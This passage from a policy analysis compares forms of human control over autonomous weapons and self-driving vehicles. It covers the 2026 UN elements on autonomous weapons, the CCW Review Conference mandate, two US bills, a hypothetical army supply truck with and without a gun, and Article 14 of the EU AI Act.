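| In the loop | Which actions need approval; the time and information for each decision | The organisation that employs the reviewer | Reviewers approve errors that testers have planted |
| On the loop | Which harms the person can stop, and how long they have | The manufacturer for warnings and controls; the employer for training and workload | Ordinary users respond too late to a surprise |
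| Remote control | The person's authority; maximum delay; staffing at the busiest time; response to a lost link | The fleet operator or armed force | Waiting times exceed the limit when many machines need help |
| Operating limits | Places, times, targets or road conditions; who may change them | The commander or fleet operator; the manufacturer for built-in enforcement | The machine leaves its limits, or the facts change before they expire |
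| Design control as default | Acceptable failure rate; test conditions; changes that require retesting | The manufacturer, to an independent assessor | Failures appear in untested conditions or after an update |
| Ethical code | The choice in plain words; forbidden grounds for choosing | The developer | Simulations show a pattern of victims that nobody chose |

The last column matters most because a company can meet many requirements on paper. Uber's test car met the main requirements that Firlej and Taeihagh list for a human on the loop. A surprise test in which a dummy crossed the road late in a shift would have been much more informative than checking those requirements.

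Such tests are also practical. A regulator that wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of supervisors respond in time needs to test 59 people if all of them succeed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A perfect result from 26 people, the number in the takeover experiment described earlier, would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. Testers would need new people for most trials, since anyone they have surprised once will expect it again. But recruiting a few dozen supervisors is far easier than driving 273 million miles, so regulators have little excuse for accepting an override based on its specification alone.

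### The UN elements on autonomous weapons

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group adopted its elements of a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the talks ran into the early hours of 5 September, and a United Nations transcript from the evening of 4 September records the chair's suggestion to "stop the clock".

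The group's work centred on direct and indirect control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care". The adopted elements include both control and judgement.

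The chair explained the main definition, in paragraph 25, shortly before the group adopted the report. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A weapon that attacks only a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified that group. The definition covers the weapon if they have chosen only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The Pentagon makes much the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

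A test based on what a weapon can do can classify it differently from the typology. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode has a human in the loop, but on the chair's reading it would probably still count as an autonomous weapon because it can fire automatically in another mode. A capability test makes sense for testing and legal review, since someone may switch modes during a battle. Rules for operators should depend on the mode in use, or they will impose the same duties on someone who approves each shot and someone who only watches.

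The rest of the text changed considerably between the July draft and the adopted version. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the main cuts.

| Subject | July draft | Adopted in September | Main type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
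| Prohibitions | No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law | Operating limits and design |
| Human judgement and control | A requirement with four specific measures | A requirement, with measures for exercising it | Direct control and operating limits |
| Life cycle | Realistic testing; adequate predictability and reliability; explainability and traceability | Risk reduction at various stages; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | Design |
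| Ethics | A reference to ethical considerations | No reference | Ethical code |

The draft's measures on human control included the ability to deactivate the weapon and a requirement that only a human change its targets or mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In the typology, a human who must approve every new target category is in the loop for that decision, even if the weapon then picks individual targets itself.

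Most of the cuts weakened indirect control. The final text dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. The new requirement that people understand the weapon is not an adequate replacement. A commander may fully understand that a weapon attacks the wrong object in one of every five trials, but the weapon is still unreliable.

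The deleted words were partly redundant, because the law of war already rules out such a weapon in most settings. The draft also required only "adequate" reliability, without defining it. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and a reference to reliability would at least have given engineers something to measure and a reason to agree on a threshold. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The United States' position is odd, because its own directive contains detailed requirements for design and testing.

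The operating limits also have gaps. An earlier version would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC objected to the removal of this restriction, citing the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon that correctly recognises the bus cannot detect that its status has changed. The July draft also lacked a ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC was still asking for one in November.

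The draft had referred to international law more broadly, but the adopted text covers only the law of war, which leaves out the human rights law that governs policing. The ICRC had warned that armed forces or police could use anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement, where officers may use force only when absolutely necessary.

It is unclear how strictly states will read what remains. Just before the adoption, Türkiye declared that the references to control don't require constant, direct human control at every phase. It also understood the rule on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised. According to the United Nations transcript, no other delegation spoke when the chair invited comments. That silence is weak evidence of agreement, since delegates still had a report to finish that night. But a state that adopts Türkiye's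 reading could meet much of the requirement through operating limits alone, so it is important that those limits be narrow.

### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

The expert group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what to do next. States and organisations came to the conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, with very different aims.

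| | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol, because more discussion would not resolve the open questions |
| China | A next mandate acceptable to all sides |
| Russia | More discussion under the treaty, no new restrictions, and freedom for each state to choose its forms of control |
| Türkiye | No step towards a legally binding instrument |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the elements and keeps broad support |
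| ICRC | Negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027 |

Campaigners, including Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties (about 55%). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

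These majorities could not decide the matter because the conference works by consensus. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews.

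The mandate is progress because the group now has to develop an instrument, not only elements of one. But a binding protocol that required "control and judgement" without measurable conditions might change little. The group could restore requirements on reliability and agree on how states should show that people have enough time to use a veto.

Defence ministries can act before 2028 through procurement, the stage at which they specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a SIPRI event on procurement in March 2026. A ministry could write the conditions for an override into a contract and refuse to pay for a weapon that doesn't meet them. This would bind only that ministry's suppliers, but it wouldn't need the agreement of 128 states.

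### Two American bills

The automated-truck part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill in Congress, combines direct and indirect control. Its main provisions cover a safety case, people aboard trucks carrying some cargoes, licensed remote operators and duties for manufacturers.

| Provision | Type of control | What would make it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Design | An independent assessor and a duty to revise the case after serious incidents or updates |
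| People aboard for some cargoes | On the loop, if they can override the truck | A defined task, and tests of whether they can do it in time |
| Licensed remote operators | Remote control | A clear distinction between driving and advising; limits on workload and delay |
| Manufacturer duties | Design | Responsibility for software after the sale, not only for the truck as delivered |

Requiring a person aboard is most useful if legislators know what the job is, because a rule that only requires someone in the cab does not reliably ensure that any particular duty is done. On a petrol tanker, that person might be there to take over the driving, or to shut a valve and warn firefighters after a crash. Driving requires constant attention, while looking after the cargo requires different training and may allow the person to rest between stops. American truck drivers also have duties unrelated to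 steering, and must generally put out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping at the roadside.

Requiring remote operators to hold an ordinary commercial licence has a similar weakness. The licence shows that someone can drive a lorry from its cab, but not that they can understand a junction from delayed video or switch quickly between trucks in different states. It is a reasonable minimum, but the company should also have to show that its remote staff can do the job.

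Ethical choices are not among these four subjects, though legislators could add a ban like Germany's on weighing people by personal characteristics.

The SELF DRIVE Act mainly concerns passenger cars. The House passed an earlier bill of the same name in 2017, but the Senate did not pass it. The version introduced in 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. It would also let a company exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal safety standards, instead of 2,500.

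These two changes belong together, because companies often want exemptions for vehicles without manual controls. As direct control disappears from 36 times as many vehicles, more depends on the safety case. Firlej and Taeihagh wanted independent assessors and noted that no basic "vision test" checks whether an automated vehicle correctly identifies its surroundings. A safety case could include such a test, but if the manufacturer alone decides whether the result is good enough, the larger exemption would increase the risk more than the safety case reduces it.

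Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would then have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

### An army supply truck on a public road

An uncrewed army truck is a good test of whether requirements transfer between the sectors. Suppose the truck is unarmed and carries spare parts on a public motorway between two American bases, and a soldier at one of the bases can answer its requests for help. The example is plausible because the US Army has already tested convoys in which uncrewed trucks follow a crewed one.

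Nearly all the physical requirements for a self-driving civilian truck also apply to an Army one, because both pose the same danger to people in the next lane. The Army therefore needs a safety case, limits on the roads and weather the truck can drive in, a safe response to a lost communications link, and enough remote staff for days when many trucks need help at once.

Most of the legal duties that apply to civilian vehicles don't carry over to military ones. Federal vehicle standards exempt vehicles built to contract specifications for the armed forces and sold directly to them. Federal trucking rules exempt transport by the government, and states must let service members drive military trucks without a commercial licence. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require the driver of a federal mail truck to get a state licence, but suggested that general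 traffic rules, such as how to turn at a corner, might still apply. A state might therefore be able to require a self-driving Army truck to stop at red lights, but not require a permit for its software.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover the truck, because it applies only to weapon systems, as the scope clause reproduced by Scharre shows. The Army has its own safety procedures, including MIL-STD-882E, but the truck falls outside the main policies of both sectors in the study. People who write rules by sector can easily overlook a machine like this, but they can still use the typology to identify which kinds of control it needs.

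Responsibility also changes, because under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An injured motorist could generally sue the government for negligence, but an exception for policy decisions might protect the Army's choice to use the truck. The Army should therefore have to show compliance itself, since a duty on the manufacturer may have little effect once the Army has approved the design.

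Some requirements need adjusting for military use. A civilian fleet operator can share crash data with investigators fairly freely, but the Army may want to keep a truck's route and cargo secret. It could give the full record to investigators with security clearance. Firefighters must also be able to get a stalled truck moved, but the Army can't let unverified callers redirect its supplies. A staffed emergency line that checks callers' identities would meet both needs, as long as the check is quick.

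### The same truck with a gun

Adding a gun to a self-driving vehicle creates a second function, and who operates it and who can intervene may differ from driving. For example, software may drive while a soldier fires by remote control. Calling the whole vehicle "autonomous" would hide the fact that the soldier is in the loop for firing but only on call for driving.

| Requirement | Supply truck | With a gun |
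|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Stop in a safe place | Also hold fire, and secure the gun until soldiers arrive |
| Stop command | Stops the truck | Separate commands for driving and firing |
| Operator | Understands traffic and the truck's limits | Also understands the gun, the targets and the rules on force |
| Operating limits | Roads, speed and weather | Also targets, area and duration |
| Testing | Traffic, faults and bad weather | Also enemies who try to provoke an attack |
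| Approval | Safety review | Also legal review and, for some guns, approval by senior officials |

How the gun selects its targets determines much of the approval process. If a soldier selects each target, the gun is at most semi-autonomous and doesn't need the Pentagon's special senior review. A gun that automatically shoots down attacking drones could also avoid that review in a war zone, because an exemption now covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A gun with the same hardware could not use this exemption if it selected people as targets.

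The gun also affects requirements that the truck already met. Stopping is usually the safest response to a problem on the road, but during an ambush it makes the truck an easy target. Sudden braking could also throw off the gun's aim just as it fires. Engineers who test the driving and the gun separately might find both acceptable and miss failures that occur only when the two operate together. The armed truck therefore needs a new safety case that includes tests of both functions together.

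The rule should also require separate people for driving and firing whenever an attack is possible. One person could probably handle both jobs on a quiet day, but attackers who block the road are likely to attack while the operator is dealing with the obstacle. If the truck detects a drone 400 metres away approaching at 20 metres per second, the drone will arrive in 20 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to deal with the roadblock can't supervise the gun in time.

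The simplest rule for an armed self-driving vehicle on an American motorway in peacetime is to keep its gun unloaded and locked. The UN elements would help little there because they cover only armed conflict. Domestic law on the use of force would apply instead, and it gives soldiers far less freedom to fire than the law of war does. A mission that starts at a base and ends at a front may therefore need different limits along the way and a human decision before the gun becomes active.

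### Could one rule cover both sectors?

The European Union has come closest to a general rule. Article 14 of its AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, guard against automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Another article will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

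These requirements cover several types of control. The ability to disregard a recommendation matters most to a person in the loop, while a stop button is useful to a person on the loop. Requiring a suitable interface is a form of design control. The article also lets oversight vary with a system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a recruitment program and a surgical robot need not have the same stop button.

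But Article 14 covers neither of the sectors in Firlej and Taeihagh's study. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to the army truck. The Act leaves road vehicles, such as a civilian version of the truck, mainly to the EU's vehicle approval laws. However, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws.

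These exclusions make sense because a general duty to provide a way to stop the system during use would prohibit missiles that nobody can recall, even if a commander had chosen the individual target seconds earlier. The duty would also do little when a car has half a second to avoid a child. Legislators could exempt missiles and emergency braking, but then very little of the rule would apply to both weapons and cars.

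A more modest rule could work if it required evidence without requiring a particular type of control. For each function that could kill someone, the organisation using the system would have to state:

1. who can decide or stop the action, and until when;
2. what information that person has, and how long they need to use it;
3. what the system does if nobody responds;
4. which limits apply, and who may change them;
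5. which tests could have shown these answers to be wrong, and who checked the results.

Often nobody can stop a robotaxi's emergency braking, so the company would have to rely on design and testing. A pilot might be able to stop a guided missile, but only until launch. Each sector's own law would then determine whether this level of control is acceptable. These laws could permit the robotaxi and the use of the missile against a ship, but forbid a weapon that searches a town for people.

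Such a rule prohibits nothing by itself. Campaigners who want every attack to have its own human decision would still need a treaty, and a cautious transport regulator would still need a safety threshold. Organisations could also fill in the answers as a formality. The requirement for independently checked tests makes this harder, because a company would have to produce its operator's response times rather than just declare that the operator can intervene.

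Secrecy is a harder problem for weapons. An enemy could use a published veto time to work out how quickly to attack, and a list of failed tests to choose decoys. Armies could submit the full answers to security-cleared assessors and a legislative committee, and publish only which kinds of control each class of weapon has. The public would learn less than it could about robotaxis, but someone outside the programme could check whether the claimed control exists.
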